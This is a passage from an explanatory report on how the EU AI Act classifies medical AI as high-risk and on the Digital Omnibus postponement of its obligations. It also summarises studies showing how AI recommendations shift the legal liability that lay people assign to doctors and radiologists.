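A medical system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Or the system may appear on the Act's own list, which includes software that classifies emergency calls or decides which emergency patients to treat first. The list would probably cover software like the Copenhagen system for recognising cardiac arrests.

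Neither article binds these systems yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, is now in force and postpones the duties. The European Parliament's reason was that the necessary technical standards and support should be in place first. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the old and new dates.

| | Original date | Date now in force |
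|---|---|---|
| Systems on the Act's own list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even then, many systems already on the market will be exempt until their developers change the design significantly, so a hospital could be using an older product in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 14. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments also clarify the scope of this grace period.

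### How liability may push clinicians

Clinicians also have to consider how a court might view their decision. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 US adults judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI recommended a treatment (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). When the AI recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted the advice than towards one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care received no similar leniency.

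Legal liability may add to the pressure on radiologists to follow an AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if no AI had been used. For the brain bleed, the share siding with the patient rose from just over half to nearly three-quarters. If the AI had also missed the abnormality, their verdicts were much the same as with no AI.

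A radiologist who expects such verdicts has a reason to act on flags she believes are false. If she overrules a correct flag, a lawyer can use the record against her, whereas an unnecessary scan rarely leads to a lawsuit. The participants read short descriptions, but real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Participants were also more lenient towards the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong, so a published error rate may help a radiologist explain in court why she overruled the software, even if few clinicians read it.
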